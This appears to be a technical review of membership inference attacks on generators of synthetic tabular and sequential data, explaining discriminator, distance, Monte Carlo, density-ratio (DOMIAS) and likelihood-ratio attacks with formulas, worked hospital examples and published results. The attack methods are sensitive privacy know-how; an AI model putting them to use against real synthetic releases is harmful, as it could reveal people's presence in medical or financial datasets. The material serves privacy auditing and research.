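# Membership inference attacks on generators of synthetic tabular and sequential data

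## Synthetic data, its generators and the membership question

Synthetic data are artificial records sampled from a generator, a model trained on real records. A synthetic table of hospital patients has the same columns as the real table and, if the generator works well, similar averages and similar relations between the columns, but its rows describe people who do not exist. Generators can also produce synthetic sequences, such as heart-rate recordings, bank transactions or GPS tracks, that resemble real ones in the same way. In a membership inference attack, the attacker takes a real person's record and tries to work out from the synthetic data whether the generator's training data contained it.

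Organisations mostly release synthetic data because they are not allowed to release real data. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, explain that European and American privacy law restricts the sharing of routine hospital records, and that hospitals often lack patient consent to share intensive care data. American law lifts its restrictions once a hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, but this does not make the patients anonymous. In one case they cite, researchers compared a Washington State hospital dataset with 81 news stories about people in hospital and identified 35 of the patients exactly. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, point out that analysts also use synthetic rows to enlarge small or unbalanced datasets, for instance on rare diseases.

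The Simulacrum, a release of this kind, imitates the records of England's National Disease Registration Service, which collects data on all cancers diagnosed in the country. According to Health Data Insight's *Background on the Simulacrum*, researchers can use it to learn the real database's layout and write their analysis code before applying for access to real patients' data. The publisher's project page, *The Simulacrum*, promises "no danger of breaching patient confidentiality", on the ground that the data contain no information about real patients.

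That common argument is weaker than it looks. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested it on several types of generator and found that an attacker who held only the synthetic dataset could infer, with high confidence, that certain unusual records had been in the original. This can happen even if the generator copies no records. Suppose a cancer dataset includes one patient aged 24, from a thinly populated district, who also has a rare blood disorder. The generator may produce five or six patients in their twenties with that disorder, scattered over neighbouring districts. None of them is the real patient, but a generator trained without that patient would probably have produced nobody similar, so an outsider who knows how rare the combination is can infer that the patient was in the original data. This hypothetical example shows why artificial rows do not rule out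 leakage, but it is not evidence that the Simulacrum leaks. Many publishers use the distance-to-closest-record check to make sure that synthetic records are not too close to real ones, but Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, consider it a poor substitute for testing the data with an attack.

Membership in a disease registry is sensitive because it reveals a diagnosis: everyone in a cancer registry has had cancer diagnosed. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) give the example of an insurance company that obtains a local hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and checks whether an applicant's records were used to generate it. Membership in a dataset drawn from the general population would tell the insurer much less.

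An outsider can learn about people from a dataset without learning whose records are in it. If an insurer learns from the data that smokers get more heart disease, it can apply that to every smoker, including those who aren't in the data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues use the smoking example to explain differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a model's output, which is the change membership attacks look for.

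### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the membership question into an experiment that anyone can run and score. For a generator it goes like this:

1. The data holder draws a training dataset from some population and trains the target model on it.
2. A coin toss decides where the target record comes from: the training dataset, which makes it a member, or a fresh draw from the same population, which makes it a non-member.
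3. The attacker receives the target record, plus whatever access to the generator or its output the rules allow.
4. The attacker returns a score, higher for records that look more like members. Anyone who needs a yes or no sets a threshold on the score.

The non-members in step 2 need to come from the same population as the members. If they came from another hospital or another year, an attacker could tell the two groups apart without looking at the generator, and the result would not measure leakage.

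Stadler and colleagues use a variant in which the attacker names the target first. The data holder then trains the generator on a dataset that contains either the target or a random person in the target's place. Repeating this many times measures the risk to one person, but it requires training many generators. Training one generator and testing it on many records takes far less computation, but gives an average over those records.

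Both versions make the generous assumption that the attacker has the complete target record. An insurer who already held every column of an applicant's cancer record would learn nothing more from the attack. The realistic danger is an attacker who knows enough columns to recognise the person but doesn't know the one fact that membership implies.

Suppose an auditor tests an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members, with the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flags 10 of the non-members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%. At the same threshold, the attack correctly flags 46 of the members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 46%. Random guessing would catch 10% of the members at this FPR, so the attack catches 4.6 times as many as chance. This TPR is realistic, since Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* that 46% was the best score in the MIDST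 challenge, a competition in attacking diffusion models for tables.

The other usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It does not depend on choosing one threshold. It equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a member and a non-member. The 46 caught members outscore the 90 unflagged non-members, so 4,140 pairs are in the right order. The 54 missed members score below the 10 flagged non-members, so 540 pairs are in the wrong order. The example does not give the order of the remaining 5,320 pairs. The AUC could therefore be anything from 0.41 to 0.95, and is 0.68 if the remaining pairs fall in random order. Neither the AUC nor the TPR at one FPR can be calculated from the other.

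*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues strongly that data holders should care about an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), 0.1% or less. It compares an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. The two have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. In a real example from the paper, a simple attack on an image classifier guessed membership correctly 60% of the time but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. It was good at recognising non-members instead.

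By that standard, an FPR of 10% is lenient. In practice, members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might ask about. If there were 100 members among 10,000 candidates, the attack in the example would correctly flag 46 members but also wrongly flag 990 non-members, so fewer than one in twenty of the people flagged would be members. Measuring attacks at a lower FPR requires more test records, because with 100 non-members the lowest FPR above zero that an auditor can observe is 1%.

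### What the attacker holds, and what counts as a record

The access permitted in step 3 greatly affects what the attacker can do. A white-box attacker has the trained model, including its weights, and can compute how well it fits any record, while a black-box attacker has only the generator's output. A black-box attacker may also hold reference data, meaning real records from the same or a similar population that were not used in training. Without them, a cluster of similar synthetic patients is hard to interpret, since the real population may have a cluster in the same place. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that a cautious publisher should assume the attacker has reference data, because publishers can't control what others collect.

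Zhumagambetov and colleagues do not test white-box attacks, arguing that a hospital can prevent them by keeping the model private. That is fair for attacks by outsiders, but a data holder who wants to test a generator before releasing anything already has the weights and has every reason to try the stronger attack.

Papers name these levels inconsistently, so the only safe way to identify the level is to check what each attacker has. Zhumagambetov and colleagues call access to synthetic output plus reference data "partial black-box", while Byun and colleagues call it "shadow-box". *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "shadow box" in its background section and "no-box" for its own experiments. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes its attack as "pure black-box" although the attacker has to know the generator's architecture.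 The confusion arises partly because in research on classifiers, including that of Yeom and colleagues, black-box access means sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs, which is impossible with a published table.

In a simple table, a record is one row that describes one person in a fixed set of columns, but a record in sequential data is longer. In the data of Zhumagambetov and colleagues, one stay in intensive care is a grid of nine measurements at 288 points in time, or 2,592 values, plus the patient's age, sex and a few other fixed attributes. Neighbouring values depend on one another, and an attack that ignores this can miss a lot of memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) adapted a strong attack that reduces a whole text to one overall error, so that it also used how the errors at different positions vary together.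 At an FPR of 0.01%, the new version uncovered up to 87.5 times more memorisation. The main experiments were on language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to heart rates, but accounting for the dependence between values should still help.

People also tend to contribute more than one sequence. The intensive care training set had 21,057 stays from 16,320 patients. An attack can test whether a particular stay was in the set or whether any of a particular patient's stays was. The latter is known as user-level membership, and it is usually what the patient would ask about. The researchers therefore divided their data by patient, so that nobody had stays among both the members and the non-members. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026) make the same point in *Finding Connections* about linked tables, where the unit to protect is a customer together with all of that customer's transactions.

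### How generators learn, and the trace of overfitting

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator network turns random noise z into a synthetic record G(z). The discriminator takes a real or synthetic record x and outputs D(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the record is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise its output on real records and lower it on synthetic ones, and updating the generator network to raise the discriminator's output on synthetic records. The discriminator's updates increase the average of log D(x) over real records plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over synthetic ones, and the generator network's updates decrease the same sum. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a zero-sum game. Ideally, training ends with synthetic records distributed exactly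 like real ones and a discriminator that outputs one half for every record. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that training is not guaranteed to reach this outcome with the networks used in practice.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real record x₀, picks a noise level t and mixes in random noise ε to get xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε. As t rises, ᾱₜ shrinks towards 0, so almost nothing of the record is left at the highest level. The network predicts ε from xₜ and t, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and ε. To make a new record, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes this procedure in full. Gaussian noise does not suit categories such as marital status, so TabDDPM,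 which Yao and colleagues describe as the first diffusion model developed specifically for tables, adds it only to the numerical columns and uses a separate random process for the categories.

Both kinds of training leave this trace because they go over the same records repeatedly. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting as the model's average loss on fresh records minus its average loss on the training records. In an overfitted GAN, the discriminator has begun to recognise particular training rows and gives them higher values than it gives other real rows. The generator network learns only through the discriminator, so its samples can drift towards those rows.

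The training objective of a diffusion model favours memorisation, because the function that exactly minimises the loss on a finite training set reproduces the training records. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied why this mostly does not happen in practice. They trained models on small greyscale photographs of faces and tracked the loss on training images and on unseen ones. The two losses were almost identical at first. Later, the training loss kept falling while the loss on unseen images rose, and some time after that the models began to reproduce training images. The training time before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million training steps.

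The pattern is broadly similar for tables. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, counted a synthetic row as memorised if its nearest training row was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The share of such rows generally grew during training before levelling off, and it was highest for very small training sets. It ranged from about 20% on one dataset to 80% on another. A fresh real row can also meet the criterion by chance, so these shares are not attack success rates. Byun and colleagues ran attacks and also found more leakage from smaller training sets. Against TVAE, a neural generator for tables that is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model, the average AUC of the most successful attack fell from 0.668 with 32 training rows to 0.587 with 128. Leakage is therefore greatest for small datasets,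 such as those on rare diseases, which people most want to enlarge.

A generator can be vulnerable to membership inference even when the gap between the losses is small. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, although their counterexample depends on someone tampering with the training algorithm. Even without tampering, the gap is an average over all records, so it can hide memorization of a few. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) counted how often TabDDPM produced near copies of each training row. It almost never copied most rows, but it copied a small number repeatedly.

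## Attacks on GANs: discriminator, generator and released samples

An attacker can use a GAN's discriminator, its generator network or the published table to infer whether a record was in the training data. This is usually easiest with the discriminator, the only part of the GAN that receives real records, and hardest with the published table.

### The discriminator and its substitutes

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis et al., 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. In its white-box attack, the attacker passes every candidate record x through the discriminator and labels the n records with the highest output D(x) as members, where n is the size of the training set. The attack works to the extent that the discriminator has overfitted.

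The paper tested this on GANs that generate images, mostly with a random tenth of a photograph collection as the training set. If an attacker labelled records as members at random, 10% of those labels would be correct. Against DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, all of the attack's member labels were correct, both for faces and for objects. Against BEGAN, which uses a different loss, only 19% were correct for objects. On a set of faces of ten often-photographed people, the attack's accuracy against DCGAN rose with longer training, from 80% after 100 passes through the training data to 98% after 400.

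Outsiders can rarely use this attack. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *GAN-Leaks* that developers normally discard the discriminator after training, since generating data does not require it. An attacker would have it only if the developers published the whole model, for instance so that others could fine-tune it.

Discarding the discriminator prevents only this attack. The discriminator has already shaped the generator during training, so any bias towards particular training rows remains in the generator's weights and samples. Hayes and colleagues exploited this by training a second GAN, the surrogate, on the target's synthetic records as if they were real. The surrogate's discriminator learns to give high values to records that resemble the target's output. If the target produces too many records close to its training data, members get higher values than non-members, and the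 attacker can rank records by these values as before.

This attack works on any type of generator because it requires only samples. It was 40% accurate for faces and 37% for objects, compared with 10% for guessing. However, it drew about 1.6 million synthetic images from the target, while an attacker who has only a published table can use only the rows in it.

An attacker with reference data can train an ordinary classifier, instead of a second GAN, to separate synthetic records from reference records. A target record that the classifier labels synthetic with high confidence lies where synthetic records are common and other real records are rare, which suggests that the generator has overfitted there. Hayes and colleagues tried this attack on images with only non-members as reference data, and it did no better than guessing. Later work on tabular data replaced the GAN discriminator with a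 supervised classifier, as Ward and colleagues describe. One example is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Such a classifier in effect estimates the ratio of synthetic to real density at each point, which DOMIAS, explained in the next section, estimates directly.

*LOGAN* also includes one medical case, a GAN trained on retina images from people with diabetic eye disease. The discriminator attack was 95% accurate and the surrogate attack 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the attacker also knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members, accuracy rose to 81%. These results look more alarming than they should, because the members were the fifth of the collection with the higher disease grades. The 20% guessing rate implies that the non-members were all the other images, with little or no disease. An attacker with examples of both groups can therefore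 score well just by learning to recognise the disease. The rules of the membership game exclude such a comparison, so the 81% is weak evidence of leakage.

### Distance to the generator's output

Chen and colleagues assume that the more likely a generator is to produce a record, the more likely that record was in its training data. Nobody can directly compute a GAN's probability of producing a record, so their attacks measure how closely the generator can reproduce the target record.

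An attacker who has the generator network G searches for the noise input z whose output comes closest to the target record x:

z* = argmin_z L(x, G(z))

Here L is a distance, which for non-image data was the sum of squared differences over all columns. An attacker who has the weights can use gradient descent to find a z that reduces this distance, taking up to 1,000 steps per record. The remaining distance L(x, G(z*)) is the score, and a small score suggests membership. An attacker who can choose z but cannot see the weights can search by trial and error, which is slower. Chen and colleagues call this case "partial black-box", but Zhumagambetov and colleagues use the term differently.

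An attacker with only released samples has no generator to search, so they take the synthetic record nearest to the target record x. This approximates a standard density estimate, the average of exp(−L(x, g)) over all synthetic records g, where L is the distance. The exponential falls so quickly with distance that the nearest record contributes most of the total, and Chen and colleagues saw almost no difference when they added more terms.

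Raw distance has an obvious weakness, which is that some records are hard for any generator to reproduce. A patient with one common diagnosis will have close synthetic neighbours whether or not the generator was trained on that patient, while a patient with nine unusual ones may have none. Chen and colleagues therefore calibrate the score. They train a reference generator on separate data from a similar population, find the closest record it can offer, and subtract:

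L_cal(x) = L(x, closest record from the target) − L(x, closest record from the reference generator)

The subtraction removes the part of the distance that is due to the record being unusual. The remainder measures how much better the target model reproduces the record than a generator that was not trained on it. The attacker needs reference data for this, even in the version that uses only the target model's released samples. Zhumagambetov and colleagues used a variant that takes less computation because it compares the target record directly with the reference records instead of training a second generator.

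Suppose, for example, that a synthetic cancer table contains ten patients, aged 22, 27, 58, 61, 64, 66, 67, 69, 73 and 78, and the attacker knows only ages. Patient A, aged 24, was in the training data, and patient B, aged 65, was not. The nearest synthetic record is two years away from A and one year away from B, so the uncalibrated attack ranks B as the likelier member. Suppose also that the youngest patient produced by a reference generator trained on other patients is 41, and another is 64. Subtracting the distance to the nearest reference record, in years, gives calibrated scores of 2 − 17 = −15 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B. A lower score indicates likelier membership, so the calibrated attack correctly ranks A above B.

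The third classic attack counts neighbours instead of measuring the distance to one. In the Monte Carlo attack of Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, the score is the share of the n synthetic records that lie within a radius r of the target record:

f(x) = (number of synthetic records g with d(x, g) ≤ r) / n

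With a radius of three years, A has two of the ten synthetic records as neighbours and scores 0.2, while B has three and scores 0.3. The order is wrong again because, as before, the count is high wherever patients are common.

The results depend heavily on the radius r. Hilprecht and colleagues got the best results by setting r to the median distance between a candidate record and its nearest synthetic record. Half of the candidates then have at least one synthetic record within the radius, and half have none. Labelling the first half as members gives the same answer as a nearest-record attack with its threshold at the median. The counts only add a ranking within that first half, since every candidate in the other half has a count of zero.

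Hilprecht and colleagues tested their attack only on images, and against single records it did only slightly better than guessing, which would be 50% accurate. On small pictures of clothing, it was 51.6% accurate against a GAN and 54.3% against a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of generator that TVAE adapts to tables. They then imagined a regulator who has two sets of 100 images and tries to identify which one a company used for training by picking the set with more high scores. This was right 70% of the time for the GAN and 90% for the VAE. A signal too weak to expose one record can therefore expose a group of them, which matters for anyone who contributed many records. Each attack used a million samples from the generator, again far more than most published tables contain.

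### Early results on patients and check-ins

Most of these first experiments used photographs, but Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on two datasets closer to what organisations want to release. One came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, and described each patient in 1,071 yes-or-no columns. The other came from Instagram check-ins and gave the latitude and longitude of each user in New York at 2,024 points in time. The target models were medGAN, designed for patient records, and WGAN-GP, a general-purpose GAN.

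The table below gives the AUC of four attacks from Chen and colleagues for training sets of 512 and 8,192 people. Both distance attacks are calibrated.

| Attack | Patients, WGAN-GP (512 / 8,192) | Patients, medGAN (512 / 8,192) | Check-ins, WGAN-GP (512 / 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own discriminator | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Search with the generator's weights | 0.90 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.58 |
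| Nearest released sample | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.57 |
| New GAN trained on released samples | 0.94 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.55 |

Attacks on the discriminator work far better than attacks on the generator or its samples. With 8,192 patients, WGAN-GP's discriminator still separated members from non-members almost perfectly, while attacks on the generator network and samples had fallen close to chance. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) likewise warns that a discriminator may leak membership even when the generator generalises well. A data holder can use an attack on the discriminator as a very sensitive test for overfitting, but the attack's score greatly exaggerates what an outsider could learn from the published rows.

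Access to the generator's weights clearly helped the attack against medGAN, but for WGAN-GP with 512 patients, using the nearest released sample worked slightly better than the full search with the weights. On these data, keeping the generator private while publishing its output would have given little extra protection in several cases. The weights were more useful for photographs of faces, where the calibrated attack on one GAN reached 0.68 with them and 0.54 without.

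Calibration often mattered more than access. With 2,048 patients, it raised the AUC of the nearest-sample attack on WGAN-GP from 0.68 to 0.84, and with 2,048 Instagram users from 0.54 to 0.72. An auditor who ran only the uncalibrated attack on the Instagram check-ins would have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing about membership. Chen and colleagues write that calibration improves the attack in all cases, but their figures show small exceptions. For medGAN with 64 patients, calibration lowered the AUC of the attack that searches with the generator's weights from 0.99 to 0.96.

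These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because people no longer choose either GAN for tabular data. They also don't include the TPR at a low FPR.

### Current GANs for tables

Most comparisons of tabular generators include CTGAN, a GAN. It rescales numerical columns with a mixture of bell curves, so that a column with several peaks keeps them, and it steers training towards rare categories so that the generator network doesn't ignore them. CTAB-GAN+ extends CTGAN to better handle long-tailed columns and columns that mix types of value.

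In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) attacked both, along with TVAE and a much cruder method called Mixup. Mixup trains no network. It takes two real rows, a and b, and publishes the blend λa + (1 − λ)b, with the weight λ drawn at random. When λ is close to 0 or 1, the blend is nearly a copy of a real person's row.

The tests used three public datasets: Adult (26,904 rows on people's income), COMPAS (2,294 rows on criminal defendants) and Credit (1,000 rows on German loan applicants). The researchers split each dataset at random 30 times, each time training on 80% of the rows and generating as many synthetic rows as there were training rows. They then ran four black-box attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. One measured the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record, one estimated the density of synthetic records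 around the target, and the other two were the Monte Carlo attack and DOMIAS.

Mixup was the most vulnerable generator throughout, with an AUC of up to 0.8 on Credit. CTGAN, CTAB-GAN+ and TVAE stayed below 0.6 for every attack on every dataset, though results varied more between splits on the two smaller datasets. Because the attacks detected leakage from Mixup, which nearly copies rows, their low scores on the other generators are not simply the result of faulty code.

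To measure usefulness, Fantino and colleagues trained the same classifier once on real rows and once on synthetic rows, and compared its accuracy, F1 score and AUC on held-out real rows. Scores barely fell with Mixup's rows, but fell noticeably on Credit with those from CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+. On COMPAS, the classifier did better when trained on CTGAN's rows than on the real data, and worse when trained on CTAB-GAN+'s. TVAE came in between, but its synthetic rows for COMPAS did not cover parts of the real data, so some of its apparent privacy may come from leaving people out. Fantino and colleagues conclude that CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ offer the best balance between privacy and usefulness.

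In most cases, the simple attack based on distance to the nearest synthetic record outperformed the newer Monte Carlo attack and DOMIAS. The Monte Carlo attack's weaker performance is not very surprising, because the study set the radius by the median rule, which leaves about half of the records tied at zero. On the smallest dataset, DOMIAS started with a reference set of only 80 rows, or 10% of the training data. Larger reference sets, up to 30%, did not significantly improve its performance on most datasets.

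An AUC below 0.6 is good evidence that these generators do not leak much about the average person when the attacker uses simple methods. Fantino and colleagues also argue that adding differential privacy would probably reduce usefulness without a meaningful gain in privacy. Their evidence does not establish this, because they report only AUC, which can stay near 0.5 while a few unusual people are fully exposed. They also left out shadow models because of the computation they require, and their four attacks include neither the calibrated distance nor the classifier trained on synthetic and reference data. Calibration made a large difference on the patient and check-in data, so leaving it out could well hide some leakage here.

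Training set size alone does not explain the differences between studies. With 1,024 patients, the calibrated nearest-sample attack reached 0.89 against WGAN-GP but only 0.55 against medGAN, on the same kind of data. CTGAN stayed below 0.6 on Credit with just 800 training rows. The model, the length of training and the number of columns probably all matter, so a data holder cannot assume that a given number of rows is safe and has to test the generator it intends to use.

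### What theory says about GAN samples

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, asked whether samples from an ordinarily trained GAN carry any privacy guarantee. They proved one result about differential privacy and one about membership inference.

A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

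P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and δ allows for exceptions to that limit. Lin and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, n samples released from a GAN trained on m records satisfy this guarantee with a δ that grows in proportion to n/m, so the guarantee is stronger with more training records and fewer released samples.

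This guarantee is very weak, because publishing n of the m real records, chosen at random, also satisfies the definition, with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. The proven protection for GAN samples therefore improves no faster than that of releasing raw data. When a publisher releases as many synthetic rows as it had real ones, as Fantino and colleagues did in their tests, the comparable raw release is the entire original table. The theorem cannot rule out serious leakage, although a GAN may leak less than the original table would. Lin and colleagues proved that the theorem's rate is the best possible, but only for a single sample and a very small ε.

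Their second result limits what any attacker can achieve with samples alone, even with an unlimited number of them. Let v be the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the real one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then, for every attack,

TPR ≤ FPR + v and AUC ≤ ½ + v − v²/2.

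If v is 0.1, for example, no attack can have an AUC above 0.595, but the first inequality still allows an attack to identify 10% of the members with no false positives.

For GANs, Lin and colleagues proved that the limit on v shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4) if the errors from imperfect training and from the network's limited flexibility are negligible. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many training records. When Chen and colleagues made the training set 16 times larger, going from 512 to 8,192 people, the AUC of the nearest-sample attack on WGAN-GP fell from 0.94 to 0.56 for patients. This fall is much steeper than the theorem guarantees, which is possible because the theorem gives only an upper limit and covers the best possible attack.

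The theorem supports the general pattern that larger training sets protect GAN samples better, but it cannot certify a particular release because it depends on constants that are unknown for real networks. It also assumes a specific relation between the training loss and the probability of producing a given generator, which Lin and colleagues say is unlikely to hold strictly in practice. The theorem does not cover an attacker who has the discriminator.

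Lin and colleagues conclude that a meaningful privacy guarantee requires special training methods, such as adding noise to the training updates or using PATE-GAN, a GAN designed for differential privacy. In an early experiment, Hayes and colleagues attacked the discriminator of a GAN trained with differential privacy. Their attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5 but was 85% accurate at ε = 28.3, and the generated images were very poor below ε = 10. In preliminary trials on tables, Fantino and colleagues also found that strict privacy settings brought the attacks close to chance but made the data much less useful.

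Chen and colleagues added so little noise to a GAN for faces that ε exceeded 10¹⁰, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. The AUC of their attack using the generator's weights still fell from 0.68 to 0.59. A little noise can weaken a known attack without offering any formal protection against a better one.

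## Attacks that compare the density of synthetic and reference data

The uncalibrated nearest-record attack and the Monte Carlo attack both take a high density of synthetic records around the target as a sign of membership, even where real records are just as dense. An attacker with reference data can also estimate the density of real records there and compare the two.

### DOMIAS and the density ratio

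Suppose a hospital publishes a synthetic table with one column, the length of each patient's stay in days. Record A belongs to a real patient who stayed 20 days, and record B to one who stayed 2 days. The synthetic density is 0.08 per day at A and 0.30 per day at B, which means that about 8% of synthetic patients stayed within half a day of 20 days and about 30% within half a day of 2 days. An attacker who uses only the synthetic density picks B as the more likely member.

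Reference data from similar patients have a density of 0.02 at A and 0.30 at B. Dividing the synthetic density by the reference density gives 4 for A and 1 for B, so an attack that uses this ratio picks A as the more likely training record. The generator produces 20-day stays four times too often, perhaps because it has overfitted to a training patient who stayed that long. Two-day stays are common in the synthetic data because they are common among similar patients.

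This ratio is the score in DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel and colleagues introduced:

score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_G is the density of the generator's output and p_R is the density of the real population. The attacker knows neither, so estimates p_G from the synthetic table and p_R from the reference data. A high ratio is evidence of local overfitting, but does not prove that the target was a member. If the generator overfitted to another patient with a 20-day stay, A would get the same score even if A was not in the training data.

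Another advantage of the ratio is that it does not depend on the units or scale of the columns. Converting the stays to natural logarithms multiplies each density by the length of the stay at that point. The synthetic density becomes 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 at A and 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 at B, so an attacker who uses it alone now picks A instead of B, although the data contain the same information. The reference densities become 0.4 and 0.6, so the ratios are still 4 and 1.

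Van Breugel and colleagues proved that the ratio p_G/p_R stays the same under any invertible transformation of the data, provided that the generator produces no records where real records have zero density. The transformation multiplies p_G and p_R by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio. The proof applies to the true densities, but an attacker's estimates of them can still change with the scale of the data.

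DOMIAS works with any density estimator. Van Breugel and colleagues tried a kernel density estimator and a flow-based estimator called BNAF. A kernel density estimator places a small bell curve on every record and averages the curves. The width of the curves, called the bandwidth, determines how smooth the estimate is. A flow-based estimator trains a neural network to convert the data into a simple distribution through invertible steps, and computes the density from that conversion.

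The comparison used a public dataset about Californian housing, with eight numerical columns, and TVAE as the target model. Replacing synthetic density alone with the ratio improved the attack more than replacing the kernel estimator with BNAF. BNAF improved it further when the attacker had plenty of data, but the kernel estimator was better with small samples. Errors in the reference density distort the score most where real records are rare. If the attacker estimates 0.01 instead of 0.02 at A, the score doubles from 4 to 8, while an error of the same size at B moves the score only from 1 to 1.03.

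DOMIAS beat the older attacks in these tests, but the conditions favored it. In the comparison of estimators, TVAE was trained on 500 rows, and the attacker had up to 10,000 reference rows. Fantino and colleagues gave DOMIAS far fewer reference rows relative to the training data, which may partly explain its weaker results in their tests.

The density ratio helps an attacker most when the target is unusual. Van Breugel and colleagues also attacked TVAE on a private dataset of about 40,000 heart failure patients with 35 columns, where half of the test records were members. Among the fifth of records that DOMIAS scored highest, 86% were members, compared with 75% for the best of the older attacks. DOMIAS was also considerably more accurate for a small group of patients on a particular type of blood pressure drug than for patients in general. Most of the older attacks made this group look safer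 than the rest, because a method that relies only on high synthetic density can rarely flag someone in a sparse region.

### The Data Plagiarism Index

Estimating a density is difficult when a table has many columns. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2024) avoided this in *Data Plagiarism Index* by counting neighbours. Their attack pools the synthetic and reference records, finds the K records nearest to the target, and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. If eight of the ten nearest records are synthetic and two are reference, the index is 8/2 = 4. If the two tables are the same size, a generator that does not overfit would produce an index of about 1.

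Unlike the Monte Carlo attack, the index adapts its radius to the target, because it always uses the same number of records. The reference records among them indicate how crowded the region is.

The index performed weakly on Adult, an income dataset. With a third of the rows used for training, its AUC was 0.510 against TabDDPM and 0.532 against a Bayesian network, a statistical generator that models which columns depend on which. The calibrated distance attack reached 0.623 against the same Bayesian network. The two attacks' scores were only loosely correlated, so the attacks partly pick out different people. For TabDDPM, the training rows with the highest index mostly described married, white, middle-aged people with high incomes and large capital gains, a small group at the edge of the data.

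### Gen-LRA, step by step

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, object that DOMIAS only tests whether the target lies in a region with too many synthetic records. They wanted to test whether the target itself helps to explain those records. Their Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack, or Gen-LRA, therefore compares two models of the real population, one of which includes the target:

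1. The attacker fits a kernel density estimate q to the reference data.
2. The attacker adds the target record x to the reference data and fits a second estimate, q₊.
3. The attacker finds the k synthetic records nearest to the target, with k = 10 as the default.
4. For each of these synthetic records s, the attacker computes how much the target's inclusion raised the logarithm of the density, and adds up the results:

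score(x) = Σ [log q₊(s) − log q(s)]

The score is the log-likelihood (the sum of log densities) of the nearby synthetic records under a model that includes the target, minus their log-likelihood under a model that leaves it out. A positive score means that including the target makes these records more likely.

The hospital example shows how this works. With m reference records, the new estimate is

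q₊(s) = [m · q(s) + K(s − x)] / (m + 1),

where K is the bell curve that the target adds. Suppose there are 99 reference records and the bandwidth is one day, which makes the curve about 0.40 high at its centre. A synthetic patient with exactly A's length of stay had a density of 0.02 before the attacker added A, and has 0.0238 afterwards. This contributes log(0.0238/0.02) = 0.174 to A's score. For a synthetic patient with exactly B's length of stay, the density rises only from 0.30 to 0.301, which contributes 0.003 to B's score. One more two-day stay explains almost nothing that the reference data did not already explain.

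The same formula shows why the attack uses only synthetic records near the target. At a synthetic record far from the target, the added curve is practically zero, so the density falls by 1% and the record contributes −0.010. This contribution would be the same whether or not the target was a member, so including thousands of such records would only add noise.

Ward and colleagues also derived an approximation of the score:

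score(x) ≈ 1/(m + 1) · Σ [K(s − x) / q(s) − 1]

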